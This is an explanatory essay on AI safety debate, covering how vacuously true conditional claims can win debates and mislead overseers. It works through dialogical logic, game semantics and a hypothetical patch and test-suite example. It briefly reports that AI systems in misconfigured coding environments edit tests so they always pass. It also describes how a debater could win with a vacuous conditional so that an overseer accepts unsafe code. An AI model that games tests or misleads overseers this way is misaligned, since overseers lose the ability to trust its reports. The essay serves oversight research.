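# Conditional claims and vacuous wins in AI safety debate

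## How AI debate works and what a vacuous win is

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge (a human or a weaker AI model) decides which of them won, and training rewards the winner. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018, and organisations including Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have worked on it since.

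A conditional claim has the form "if p then q", where p is the antecedent and q is the consequent. On the standard textbook reading, a debater who asserts such a claim can win vacuously, by showing that p is false or that q is true without showing any link between the two. Philosophers have written at length about the puzzle behind this, but published work on AI debate seldom treats conditionals directly, so most of what can be said about vacuous wins in AI debate is inferred from logic.

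### The debate game

Debate is meant to help with scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small choices about data and method, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly.

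*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who might be instructed to favour the agent that said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, an agent can give the user an answer without a debate.

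Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska; the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no further point that it expects to change the judge's mind. Nobody lists all the considerations for and against each place. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to read, and the debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that when both debaters are strong, one path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which moves were best. For the same reason, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments.

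They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In the analogy, an efficient algorithm H replaces the human judge. A single agent who supplies an answer x for H to check can handle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(question, x) = 1", which make up the class NP. When an opponent can reply with y, the first agent wins only if there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who applies H without error.

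With real judges and real AI systems, much depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in this game, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a liar tends to lose to an honest opponent, and training should push both agents towards the truth. In the announcement of the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving conceded that people might be poor judges because they are not smart enough or because they believe what they want to believe.

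By 2026 researchers had made debate work as a training method on narrow tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports that a language model trained on mathematics problems exploited its judge's errors less when it faced an opponent, provided that the opponent's critiques had a length limit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports encouraging results with human judges and mixed ones with AI judges. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, for problems that break into sub-problems in a sufficiently stable way. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works where there is no answer key, and Buhl and colleagues did not think in 2025 that debate could support a strong argument that an AI system is aligned.

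### The material conditional

Debate involves conditional claims even when nobody says "if". A debater usually defends a large claim by splitting it into smaller ones. Li and colleagues describe the simplest way to recombine them, which is to hold that the original claim is correct if all the supporting sub-claims are. A reply to the forum essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes the judge's task similarly, with a human needing to be able to verify at each step that the answer is right, assuming the answers below it are right. Sometimes the debaters dispute only the step itself. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters going through a long mathematical proof who agree on three statements and disagree only about a fourth, which one of them thinks follows.

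On the simplest account, "if p then q" is false when p is true and q is false, and true in every other case. This is the material conditional, and it is equivalent to "either p is false or q is true". The account goes back to Philo of Megara in antiquity, and Gottlob Frege, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell built it into modern logic. In the table, the proponent asserts and defends the claim, and the opponent attacks it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*.

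| p | q | "If p then q" | Vacuous win open to the proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes, because q holds anyway |
| true | false | **false** | none |
| false | true | true | yes, on either ground |
| false | false | true | yes, because p is false |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the usual argument for these entries. Everyone accepts modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and p to q. If a conditional could be true while p was true and q false, that inference would lead from truths to a falsehood, so the second row must be "false". The argument for the other rows uses the remark "if it's a square, it has four sides", said about a figure nobody has seen. The remark is true whether the figure is a square, a non-square rectangle or a triangle, and those possibilities cover the three remaining rows. If the truth of a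 conditional depends only on whether its parts are true, which many philosophers deny, then every conditional in those rows must be true.

The square example also shows why the table isn't enough to distinguish a vacuous win from an honest one. If the figure is a triangle, a proponent who argues from the definition of a square has still shown a link and deserves to win. Another proponent could measure the figure, report that it has three sides and so isn't a square, and win the same claim in the same row without showing any link. The table shows which rows allow a vacuous win, but whether the proponent has taken one depends on the argument.

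In 1912, C. I. Lewis pointed out the oddity that "if p then q" follows from "not p", and also from q, whatever the two sentences are about. Logicians call these results the paradoxes of material implication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* credits Hugh MacColl with this example: for any man called John, on the material reading, either his being a physician implies that he has red hair, or his having red hair implies that he is a physician. This holds because the two conditionals cannot both be false. A debater can therefore win at least one of the two conditionals joining any two unrelated sentences.

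### The test-suite example

Suppose an AI agent has written a patch (a change to a program's code), and the developers run a test suite (a set of automatic checks) before they accept any change. Two debaters argue over the claim "If the test suite passes, the patch is safe." This hypothetical example applies the truth table to debate.

Suppose the patch only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. The proponent points out that the patch is safe because it cannot change what the program does. The claim "if the test suite passes, the patch is safe" is therefore true, since refuting it would require the suite to pass and the patch to be unsafe. Neither debater has discussed the tests, which might cover the whole program or check nothing.

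Now suppose the patch opens a security hole. One of the tests contacts a server that the company switched off a year ago, so the suite fails on every patch. The proponent defends the claim "If the test suite passes, the patch is safe" by producing the log of failures. Because the antecedent is false, the conditional is true, and the proponent wins even though the patch is unsafe. The proponent could use the same log to win a debate for "If the test suite passes, the patch is unsafe."

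An overseer who hears either verdict may well keep the sentence as a rule and accept later patches whenever the suite passes. But the debate was about one patch, and under the rule a pass counts as evidence that any patch is safe. The proof that the spelling correction was harmless doesn't show that the next patch is. If the next patch rewrites the login code and the tests don't cover that code, the suite passes and the overseer accepts an unchecked change.

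In the dead server example, the rule has no effect at first because no patch passes. The damage begins when somebody repairs or deletes the failing test, because patches then start to pass and nobody has shown that a pass means anything. The AI agent itself could cause this. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, AI systems often cheat by editing test cases so that they always pass.

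People also mislead one another with true conditionals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on indicative conditionals gives a similar example for each version of the patch. In one, someone who knows that all the players have flu says that if it rains, the match is off. This is true, but the listener will expect a match if it stays dry. In the other, from David Lewis, a speaker says of some safe mushrooms, "You won't eat those and live." The statement is true because the hearer then doesn't eat them.

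An example about a job offer in the same entry shows how much the two readings can differ, and its numbers also fit the test suite. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the suite fails, a 1 per cent chance that it passes on a safe patch, and a 9 per cent chance that it passes on an unsafe patch. The material conditional is false only in the last case, so its probability is 91 per cent. Among the patches that pass, however, only one in ten is safe. A judge who asked only whether the material conditional was probably true would side with the proponent, and an overseer who then relied on the rule would be wrong about nine out of ten patches that pass.

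### When a vacuous conditional does no harm

A vacuous conditional is usually harmless as one step in a complete argument. Suppose the question is whether the patch is safe, and the proponent argues that the suite passes, that if the suite passes the patch is safe, and that the patch is therefore safe. The opponent can attack the first premise separately. If the suite never passes, that premise is false, and one flaw is enough for the opponent to win. If the patch is safe anyway, the argument has reached a true conclusion from a false premise, and a judge who accepts the conclusion is still right about the patch. The conclusion cannot be false if both premises are true, since even the material conditional obeys modus ponens. However, the opponent has to know which premise to attack. An opponent who spends the debate on the conditional will lose, because the proponent can use the log of failures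 to show that the conditional is vacuously true, even though the same log refutes the first premise.

The problem has had little chance to arise in debate experiments so far. In the work of Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct, so a vacuous step on the way to a right answer carries no penalty. Their tasks are also mathematical, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on indicative conditionals, the main defects of the material conditional do not show up in mathematics. The defects are harder to tolerate in claims about the world, where people often need to tell good conditionals from bad ones even when they think the antecedent is unlikely. Oversight involves many claims like this, such as "if the model gets network access, it will stay within its instructions" and "if the alarm sounds, someone will respond."

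Vacuous wins become a problem when the question under debate is itself a conditional. The opponent then has no separate premise to attack, and evidence that p is false helps the proponent. A judge who reads the whole debate can see how the proponent won, but the eventual user may not, because in Irving and colleagues' design the trained system can answer without a debate. A system that had been rewarded for vacuous wins could tell a user that the patch is safe if the suite passes, and the user would have no log of the suite's failures. A complete argument can cause the same problem if the judge takes its conditional step to assert a link between the conditional's two parts and later relies on that link.

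There are four main views on how a debate should treat a vacuous win. The first is that the win should stand, because a proponent who has met every attack the rules allow has won fairly. The second is that the opponent should get extra attacks, such as demanding that p be possible, that the proponent use p to reach q, or that p make a difference to q. The third is that the debate should be void when p is false, just as a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club is off when the card turns out to be a heart. The fourth is that the rules should stay as they are and the judge should be trusted to decide whether the proponent has given p any real bearing on q.

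## The view that the win is legitimate: the rules of dialogical logic

Defenders of vacuous wins can draw on dialogical logic, which explains words such as "if", "and" and "not" by the moves two players may make in an argument. Paul Lorenzen proposed the approach in 1958, and he and Kuno Lorenz developed it as a foundation for constructive mathematics. Under its standard rules, a proponent can win some conditionals without using the antecedent and others without asserting the consequent. Logicians have worked out exactly which claims a proponent can always win.

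### The rule for "if A then B"

Dialogical logic has two kinds of rule. One kind, the particle rules, sets how players attack and defend each form of claim. For "A and B", the attacker picks one half and the defender must assert it. For "A or B", the defender picks which half to assert. To attack "not A", the attacker asserts A, and the defender has no defence but may attack A in turn. To attack "if A then B", the attacker also asserts A. The defender can then answer by asserting B, or can instead attack A, which the attacker must then defend (Catta, Moot and Retoré, 2020, *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment*).

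According to Piecha's article *Dialogical Logic* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditional has its rule because someone who claims that A implies B has to be able to argue for B when granted A.

Structural rules govern the game as a whole. Alama (2013), in *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games*, lists four, following the logician Walter Felscher:

- The proponent may assert an atomic claim only after the opponent has asserted it. (An atomic claim has no logical parts; "the patch is safe" is one.)
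- A player may answer only the most recent attack that is still open.
- A player may answer each attack at most once.
- The opponent may attack each of the proponent's assertions at most once.

The players take turns, and the proponent wins by making a move that leaves the opponent with no legal reply.

The most important rule here is the restriction on atomic claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Formal Rule or Copy-Cat Rule. It stops the proponent from relying on any basic claim that the opponent might not accept. The entry traces the idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, where the best ground for an assertion is that the other side has already conceded it. The rule seems to burden the proponent heavily, but the opponent can attack a conditional only by asserting its antecedent, and so must concede something in order to attack. Wilfrid Hodges, cited in the same entry, observes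 that some attacks in these games amount to helping the adversary.

### Two vacuous wins, move by move

In these games, → means "if … then", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and ¬ "not". The claim p→(q→p) reads "if p, then if q then p".

| Move | Player | Move made | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | p→(q→p) | opening claim |
| 1 | Opponent | p | attacks move 0 |
| 2 | Proponent | q→p | answers move 1 |
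| 3 | Opponent | q | attacks move 2 |
| 4 | Proponent | p | answers move 3 |

The proponent may assert p at move 4 because the opponent asserted it at move 1. Atomic claims cannot be attacked, and the opponent has already used its one attack on each of the proponent's other assertions, so the proponent wins. Neither player uses q after move 3. If p is "the patch is safe" and q is "the test suite passes", the play corresponds to the spelling correction in the test-suite example. The opponent has conceded that the patch is safe, and the proponent wins "if the suite passes, the patch is safe" by repeating that concession.

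In the next play the proponent never asserts the consequent. The claim is (p∧¬p)→q, "if p and not p, then q".

| Move | Player | Move made | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | (p∧¬p)→q | opening claim |
| 1 | Opponent | p∧¬p | attacks move 0 |
| 2 | Proponent | asks for the left half | attacks move 1 |
| 3 | Opponent | p | answers move 2 |
| 4 | Proponent | asks for the right half | attacks move 1 |
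| 5 | Opponent | ¬p | answers move 4 |
| 6 | Proponent | p | attacks move 5 |

The opponent has no defence against an attack on ¬p and cannot attack p, so the proponent wins. Since q plays no part, it could be any claim. The moves after the opening are the ones Piecha gives for ¬(p∧¬p), the principle that a claim and its negation are never both true. They depend on a rule that the proponent, unlike the opponent, may attack the same assertion twice.

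Few debaters would defend a conditional with an openly contradictory antecedent. Usually the antecedent just happens to be false, and the formal game does not let the proponent win on that basis. Suppose the proponent opens with p→q, where p and q are atomic. The opponent asserts p. The proponent may not assert q, because the opponent hasn't, and cannot attack p. The proponent therefore has no move left, even if everyone outside the game knows that p is false.

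The falsehood of p helps the proponent only once it has been stated in the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version in which the opponent states some concessions before play begins. Suppose the opponent concedes ¬p, "the suite does not pass", as it would have to in the dead server example once it had seen the log. The proponent claims p→q, the opponent attacks by asserting p, and the proponent uses p to attack the earlier ¬p. The opponent loses because it has asserted both p and ¬p.

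### One win and a winning strategy

A proponent can also win because the opponent played badly. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is (p∨q)→p. The opponent attacks by asserting p∨q, the proponent asks which of the two holds, and the opponent answers p. The proponent then repeats p and wins, even though p does not follow from p∨q. If the opponent had answered q, the proponent would have had no way to assert p and could only have attacked p∨q again, to which the opponent could have given the same answer.

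A proponent can also lose while defending a valid claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example (p∧q)∨(p→p), which is valid because p→p is valid. A proponent who chooses to defend p∧q loses.

For this reason logicians call a claim valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy for it. A winning strategy is a tree that gives one reply for each of the proponent's turns, has a branch for every move open to the opponent, and ends every branch in a win for the proponent. The plays for p→(q→p) and (p∧¬p)→q are already complete winning strategies, because the opponent never had more than one possible move.

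An AI debate is a single play. Stronger debaters make its result more reliable for a claim like (p∨q)→p, because a better-trained opponent would answer q. But training will not remove the vacuous wins in the two tables while the rules stay as they are, because even the strongest opponent has no better move. A defender of the rules would reply that a sound claim ought to win however well the opponent plays.

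### When facts settle the atomic claims

Debates about patches, budgets or medical trials depend on facts, but the formal game contains none. *Dialogue Semantics versus Game Theoretical Semantics* (1978) makes this complaint about Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogues, calling them "parlour games" because they involve no interaction with anything outside language.

A simple remedy for the complaint is to drop the Copy-Cat Rule and let either player assert any true atomic claim but no false ones. *Type-theoretic dispute protocols*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, describes the dialogue game in this form. For a conditional with atomic parts, the four possible plays are very short.

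| p | q | Opponent's attack | Proponent's answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | asserts p | asserts q | proponent |
| true | false | asserts p | none available | opponent |
| false | true | none available | none needed | proponent |
| false | false | none available | none needed | proponent |

The proponent of "if p, then q" wins exactly when the material conditional is true. When p is false, the opponent cannot assert p, which is required to attack the conditional. The opponent therefore loses without the proponent having to show that p is false or make another move.

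Play takes longer when the antecedent has parts. "The suite passes" means that every test in it passes. The opponent may assert this even though it is false, because a claim about every test is not atomic. The proponent counterattacks by naming the test that contacts the dead server, and the opponent must now assert that this particular test passes. The opponent can't do so and loses, and the players never debate whether the patch is safe.

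### Felscher's theorem and changes to the structural rules

Lorenz claimed early on that the formal game matches intuitionistic logic, a constructive logic that does not accept "p or not p" as a general law. His proof had gaps, as Alama notes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felscher gave the first correct and complete proof in 1985. Felscher proved that the proponent has a winning strategy for a claim if and only if the claim is provable in intuitionistic logic. His proof includes procedures for converting any winning strategy into a formal derivation and vice versa.

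The theorem makes it hard to dismiss the two vacuous wins as loopholes in the wording of the rules, since both claims are theorems of a well-understood logic. Intuitionists explain a proof of "if A then B" as a construction that converts any proof of A into a proof of B, and this explanation doesn't require the construction to use the proof of A. In *Is Game Semantics Necessary?*, Blass describes the matching idea in computing, where p→(q→p) corresponds to a function K that takes x, then y, and returns x without using y, so that (Kx)y = x.

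Intuitionistic logic is still stricter than the material reading in some ways. One example is Hugh MacColl's case of the physician and the red hair, (p→q)∨(q→p). The opponent asks which half the proponent will defend. If the proponent chooses p→q, the opponent asserts p and the proponent has no reply. Choosing q→p fails in the same way.

Piecha shows that if the proponent may also answer earlier attacks, and answer them more than once, the game becomes one for classical logic, the standard textbook system. After the opponent asserts p, the proponent can go back to the original question and say q→p instead. The opponent attacks by asserting q, and the proponent answers with p, which the opponent has already asserted. So whether a debater can win MacColl's claim depends on two rules about when a player may answer an attack, neither of which is about conditionals.

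Other small changes to the rules cause worse problems. In a reasonable first attempt at a logic between intuitionistic and classical logic, Alama let the proponent assert p once the opponent had asserted either p or ¬p. This gives the proponent a winning strategy for ¬p→p, since the opponent has to attack by asserting ¬p and the proponent may then answer p.

In *A curious dialogical logic and its composition problem*, Alama and Uckelman (2010) ask whether, under a given set of rules, a proponent who can always win both A and "if A then B" can also always win B. They call this the composition problem. The answer is no if the rules let the proponent assert atomic claims freely when defending an "or". The proponent can then win p∨p by asserting p, and can also win (p∨p)→p, but has no winning strategy for p because a game cannot open with an atomic claim.

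### Hintikka's game and Blass's games

Jaakko Hintikka designed a different game, in which facts settle atomic claims from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains its rules. One player tries to show that a sentence is true, and the other that it is false. The first player chooses which half of an "or" to continue with, the second chooses for an "and", and they swap roles at a "not". The first player has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true.

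A conditional can be written in this game as "not A, or B". The player who asserts it makes the first choice, either to defend B or to exchange roles and attack A. The other half is then dropped, so no single play contains moves about both A and B. A proponent who knows a good reason why A leads to B cannot present it, and the resulting win looks just like a vacuous one. The opponent also concedes nothing, so a defender of vacuous wins cannot argue here that the opponent granted A.

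Coquand (2026), in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, also treats the conditional as "not A, or B", but lets the proponent go back and change a choice. The proponent can therefore use the opponent's answer about A to defend B. Coquand's example is the claim that if a function f has a least value, then there is a number u for which f(u) ≤ f(u+1). The proponent asks where the least value is, and the opponent answers a. If f(a) ≤ f(a+1), the proponent offers a as u. Otherwise, the proponent points out that f(a+1) is smaller than f(a), so f(a) is not the least value.

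Here the proponent uses the antecedent to find what the consequent requires. But a proponent could also win without using the antecedent. Coquand later uses a function whose values begin 10, 8, 3, 27. Counting from zero, f(2) is 3 and f(3) is 27, so the proponent could offer 2 without ever asking about the minimum. Both plays count equally as wins.

The games that logicians devised for linear logic can leave a conditional's antecedent unused, although the logic itself looks more promising for excluding vacuous wins. Jean-Yves Girard invented linear logic to track how often an argument uses each assumption, and its conditional, written A⊸B, is supposed to use A exactly once. In the game for A⊸B, the players keep their roles in B and swap them in A. According to *Semantics of Interaction* (2013), the first move must be in B and only the proponent can switch between the two parts. A proponent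 who can win in B therefore never has to enter A. *Dynamic Game Semantics* (2016) acknowledges in a parenthesis that, strictly, a linear function uses its input at most once, because a play may contain no moves in A.

The first games for linear logic, which Andreas Blass published in 1992, have the same feature. A proponent who has to derive A from A and B can copy the opponent's moves from one A to the other and leave B untouched. Abramsky and Jagadeesan (2013), in *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic*, illustrate copying with a chess player who plays white against one of Karpov and Kasparov and black against the other. The player relays each champion's moves to the other and can beat one of them without knowing much about chess. Blass's games allow unused assumptions, so Abramsky and Jagadeesan say the games really model affine logic, a relative of linear logic that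 permits such assumptions.

Blass later described a version that blocks this win by requiring the players to finish every part of the game. The proponent then has to enter B and may have no move there. This requirement resembles those that relevance logicians place on a conditional, and it means that winning in one part is no longer enough.

### The case for letting the win stand

The most direct defence of the win is that the attacker asserted A. Anyone who denies "if A then B" holds that A is true and B is not, so anyone who attacks the conditional should be prepared to defend A. In the dead server example, the opponent claimed that every test passes, but one did not. An opponent who loses because its own assertion was false has no obvious complaint against the proponent.

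However, the opponent had to make that assertion to attack the conditional at all. Suppose its real objection is that the tests check nothing relevant to security. The rules don't allow that objection, so the opponent must either claim that the suite passes, which is false, or leave the conditional unchallenged.

The defence also assumes that the rules capture what a conditional means. In a 2001 exchange, Hodges and Krabbe disagreed about whether they could. Hodges argued that logical games provide useful metaphors but explain very little, and that some standard explanations in terms of competition fail. Krabbe defended Lorenzen's dialogues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what a player achieves by winning, which anyone who explains logic through games has to answer. In AI debate, a win gives an overseer a verdict to act on. By that standard, the proponent must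 follow the rules and the verdict must also be useful.

A stronger argument is that someone who has won "if A then B" and "if B then C" should be able to win "if A then C". Abramsky and Jagadeesan prove that winning strategies in their games combine this way. The proponent runs both strategies at once, uses each one's moves in B as the opponent's moves against the other, and shows the real opponent only the moves in A and C. AI debate needs something similar, because debaters support large claims with many smaller ones.

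Vacuous conditionals are useful in such chains. For one set of rules, Alama and Uckelman prove that a winning strategy for B can always be turned into a winning strategy for "if A then B", whatever A is. The proponent lets the opponent assert A, ignores it and defends B. Suppose a release checklist asks separately whether a patch is safe if the tests pass and if they fail. If the patch only corrects spelling and the proponent has proved it safe, the proponent should win both claims. A rule against vacuous wins could make it lose both, even though it has proved more than the checklist asked for.

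The failures that Alama and Uckelman found are a good reason to test any new rule before using it, but they do not show that composition depends on accepting vacuous wins. Abramsky and Jagadeesan revised Blass's games to fit linear logic more closely. Their version does not allow unused assumptions as Blass's did, and its strategies still combine. A designer could therefore exclude at least some vacuous wins and still let arguments be chained together.

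Defenders can also point out that an honest debater who plays well never loses with a true conditional. According to *Type-theoretic dispute protocols*, in the version where facts settle atomic claims, the proponent has a winning strategy for every true claim and the opponent has one for every false claim. Allowing any extra attack might put a true claim at risk. The guarantee of a winning strategy is an advantage, but it applies to claims that are true on the material reading. In the dead server example, that includes both of the opposing claims about the patch, so the guarantee will not reassure someone who already doubts that reading.

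Finally, a defender can say that the overseer chose the wrong claim for the debate. An overseer who wants a rule for future patches should ask for a debate on "for every patch, if the suite passes on it, it is safe". The particle rule for "every" lets the attacker, here the opponent, choose the example. The opponent can pick a rewrite of the login code that passes the tests and contains a security hole, and the proponent can no longer win by talking about a spelling correction.

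This reply works well when the vacuous win came from a consequent that was true in one case, but it helps less when the antecedent is never true. As long as the dead server makes the suite fail on every patch, the opponent has no passing patch to choose, so the proponent wins the general claim vacuously too.

### Disputes with a mechanical adjudicator

Blockchain developers have a practical use for games of this kind. A contract on a blockchain can run a program but cannot observe events elsewhere. *Type-theoretic dispute protocols* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who want to pass an asset back and forth without recording each transfer on the chain. To transfer it, the current owner sends the other person a signature of the current time. When Alice wants to withdraw the asset, the contract requires her to provide a signature from Bob. Bob then has a chance to produce a signature from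 Alice with the same or a later time, which would mean that she had handed the asset back. If he fails within a reasonable time, she wins.

To avoid inventing a new game for every dispute, Ben Jones and Karl Floersch drew on dialogical logic to specify a "universal adjudicator" that can interpret any proposition as a game. The post proposes another design with the same aim. The proponent submits a program meant to be evidence for the claim, and the opponent submits one meant to turn any such evidence into an impossible result. The adjudicator runs the opponent's program on the proponent's. Each player may leave holes where the code stops. If the run reaches a hole, the player who left it loses.

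A vacuous win here takes the form of an empty function. Suppose the claim is "if someone has revealed the secret, then q", and nobody has revealed it. The proponent submits a function that takes the secret as input and contains only a hole. The opponent's program must supply the secret to reach that hole. Because it doesn't have the secret, it must leave a hole of its own at that point. The run stops there, and the proponent wins without the function being called. The post uses such a function to show that no one has revealed the secret, and it works equally well for any q. If the secret is public, the opponent supplies it, the run reaches the proponent's hole, and the proponent loses.

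The view is most persuasive in this setting. The adjudicator doesn't have to judge relevance, both sides can check its work, and the dispute is only about what has happened so far. If Bob has no later signature, Alice should win. But such a verdict can quickly become outdated. If someone published the secret the next day, the empty function would no longer be enough to win.

### Games that false claims can win

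False claims are guaranteed to lose only if the opponent can find the winning moves. Coquand had earlier used games in which a player may offer a whole function as a move, and had relied on the opponent being "continuous", meaning that it looks at only finitely many values of the function before answering. Coquand reports Stefano Berardi's observation that some false claims have a strategy that beats every continuous opponent.

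One such claim is that there is a function f such that, for every number x, there is a number y with f(x) = 0 and f(y) ≠ 0. It cannot be true, because f would have to be zero everywhere and also non-zero somewhere. The proponent begins with the function that is 1 everywhere. After each answer, it goes back and offers a new function with one more value changed to 0, so the nth function is 0 below n and 1 from n onwards.

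To refute the nth function, the opponent has to name an x that is at least n. As n grows, the functions look more and more like the one that is 0 everywhere. A continuous opponent, which checks only finitely many values, eventually cannot tell the nth function from the zero function and names an x below n. The proponent then offers n as y and wins.

An opponent that always finds a non-zero value never loses, but the debate never ends. Berardi also proved that in any endless debate of this kind, exactly one player is responsible for its not ending.

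Coquand compares this with an example from Sergei Soloviev that needs only a difference in computing power. The false claim is that some value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, is at least as large as every number. The proponent tries the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each time the opponent must name a number larger than the function's value at that input. If the opponent can use only primitive recursive methods, a broad class of computations that cannot keep up with the Ackermann function, it eventually names a number that is too small. Coquand concludes that a player with more resources can lead a player with fewer to believe a false statement.

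The defence of vacuous wins has the same weakness, although these claims are not vacuous conditionals. That defence depends on the proponent having met every attack the rules allow, but in a real debate the proponent has met only the attacks that one opponent managed to make. Conditionals are especially vulnerable to this problem, because the opponent has to establish the antecedent before it can press the attack. For example, to successfully attack the claim "if any input crashes the login code, the system raises an alarm," the opponent must produce an input that crashes the code. If such an input exists but the opponent cannot find it, the proponent wins even if no alarm would sound, just as easily as if the code never crashed.

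## The view that the opponent needs extra attacks

Under the standard rules, an opponent can attack "if p then q" only by asserting p. On the second view of vacuous wins, the opponent needs more ways to attack, so that it can question the link between p and q without asserting p.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to add such attacks to AI debate. The idea would suit the theoretical work on debate, which, as Li and colleagues explain, consists largely of designing rules that constrain the debaters and tell the judge how to evaluate their arguments. The nearest existing rule comes from *Writeup*, in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research by a team at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Under that rule, a debater who thinks the other side has framed the debate misleadingly can turn it into a debate about which answer is better, given what both sides have said in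 the round. In the dead server example, the opponent could use the rule to argue that even an accurate log of failed tests is no reason to think the patch safe. The rule doesn't specify what the proponent would then have to show about p and q, but logicians have worked out more specific demands.

### Four extra attacks

An opponent could make any of four demands instead of asserting p. The definitions in the table adapt ideas from logic to debates about facts, and nobody has tried them on AI systems.

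| Extra attack | The opponent asks for | The proponent's defence | The proponent loses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility attack | a situation in which p is true | describes one | the opponent shows that the situation contradicts itself or an agreed fact |
| Difference attack | a situation in which q is false | describes one | the opponent shows that the situation contradicts itself or an agreed fact |
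| Use attack | the step at which p helps to establish q | points to the step | the opponent reaches q by the same argument with p left out |
| Truth attack | p itself | asserts p and defends it | the opponent defeats that defence |

If the opponent's objection fails, the proponent wins.

The possibility attack reverses the result in the dead server example. The opponent asks for a situation in which the suite passes, and the proponent describes one in which every test succeeds. The opponent then points to the dead server and wins, using the same log the proponent would have used to win the standard game.

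The difference attack works against the spelling correction. The proponent has to describe a situation in which this patch is unsafe, and can't, because the patch changes only a comment. To answer the attack, a proponent needs only one situation in which the conclusion is false. For example, a proponent who claims that the street gets wet if it rains can describe a situation in which the street is dry, and doesn't have to show that only rain can wet it.

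The structural rules that Felscher used let the opponent attack each assertion only once, so it would have to choose between the standard attack and the extra ones. An opponent who tried the possibility attack on the spelling correction would lose, because the suite may well pass, and the judge would never learn that the difference attack would have won.

### Connexive dialogues

The possibility and difference attacks have a precedent in connexive logic, a family of logics in which no claim implies its own negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Dialogical Systems for Non-Classical Logics*, Aristotle seems in some passages to treat "if A then not A" as a contradiction. On the material reading, it is true whenever A is false, so it is not a contradiction.

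Adding Aristotle's principle to classical logic doesn't fix this. Classically, ¬(p→¬p) implies p, and ¬(¬p→p) implies ¬p, so accepting both principles leads to a contradiction. Rahman and Rückert (2001), in *Dialogical Connexive Logic*, instead introduce a new conditional, ⇒, with its own rules of attack. They require that the antecedent not be inconsistent and that the consequent not be a logical truth, two conditions they take from Hugh MacColl, who gave the example of the physician with red hair. Rückert (2007), in *Dialogues as a Dynamic Framework for Logic*, reprints the paper with corrections.

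Someone who attacks A⇒B can choose between three moves:

- The standard attack is to assert A, and the defender replies by asserting B.
- The attack "?front" obliges the defender to state VA, which means that A could be true.
- The attack "?back" obliges the defender to state FB, which means that B could be false.

If the attacker challenges VA or FB, the players open a subdialogue, a smaller game inside the main one. The defender begins it by asserting A if the challenge was to VA, or "not B" if it was to FB. Inside the subdialogue, the Copy-Cat Rule switches to the challenger, who may assert an atomic claim only after the defender has asserted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because the defender has said only that some suitable situation is conceivable, and so gets to describe it, while the challenger has to find a contradiction in the description. The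 only attacks that players may bring from the main dialogue into the subdialogue are the standard attacks on conditionals.

Under the standard rules, the proponent can always win a debate over (p∧¬p)→q, "if p and not p, then q", but with the new conditional the opponent can always win it.

| Move | Player | Move made | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | (p∧¬p)⇒q | opening claim |
| 1 | Opponent | ?front | asks whether the antecedent could be true |
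| 2 | Proponent | V(p∧¬p) | answers that it could |
| 3 | Opponent | ?V | challenges move 2 and opens the subdialogue |
| 4 | Proponent | p∧¬p | describes the situation |
| 5 | Opponent | asks for the left half | attacks move 4 |
| 6 | Proponent | p | answers move 5 |
| 7 | Opponent | asks for the right half | attacks move 4 |
| 8 | Proponent | ¬p | answers move 7 |
| 9 | Opponent | p | attacks move 8 |

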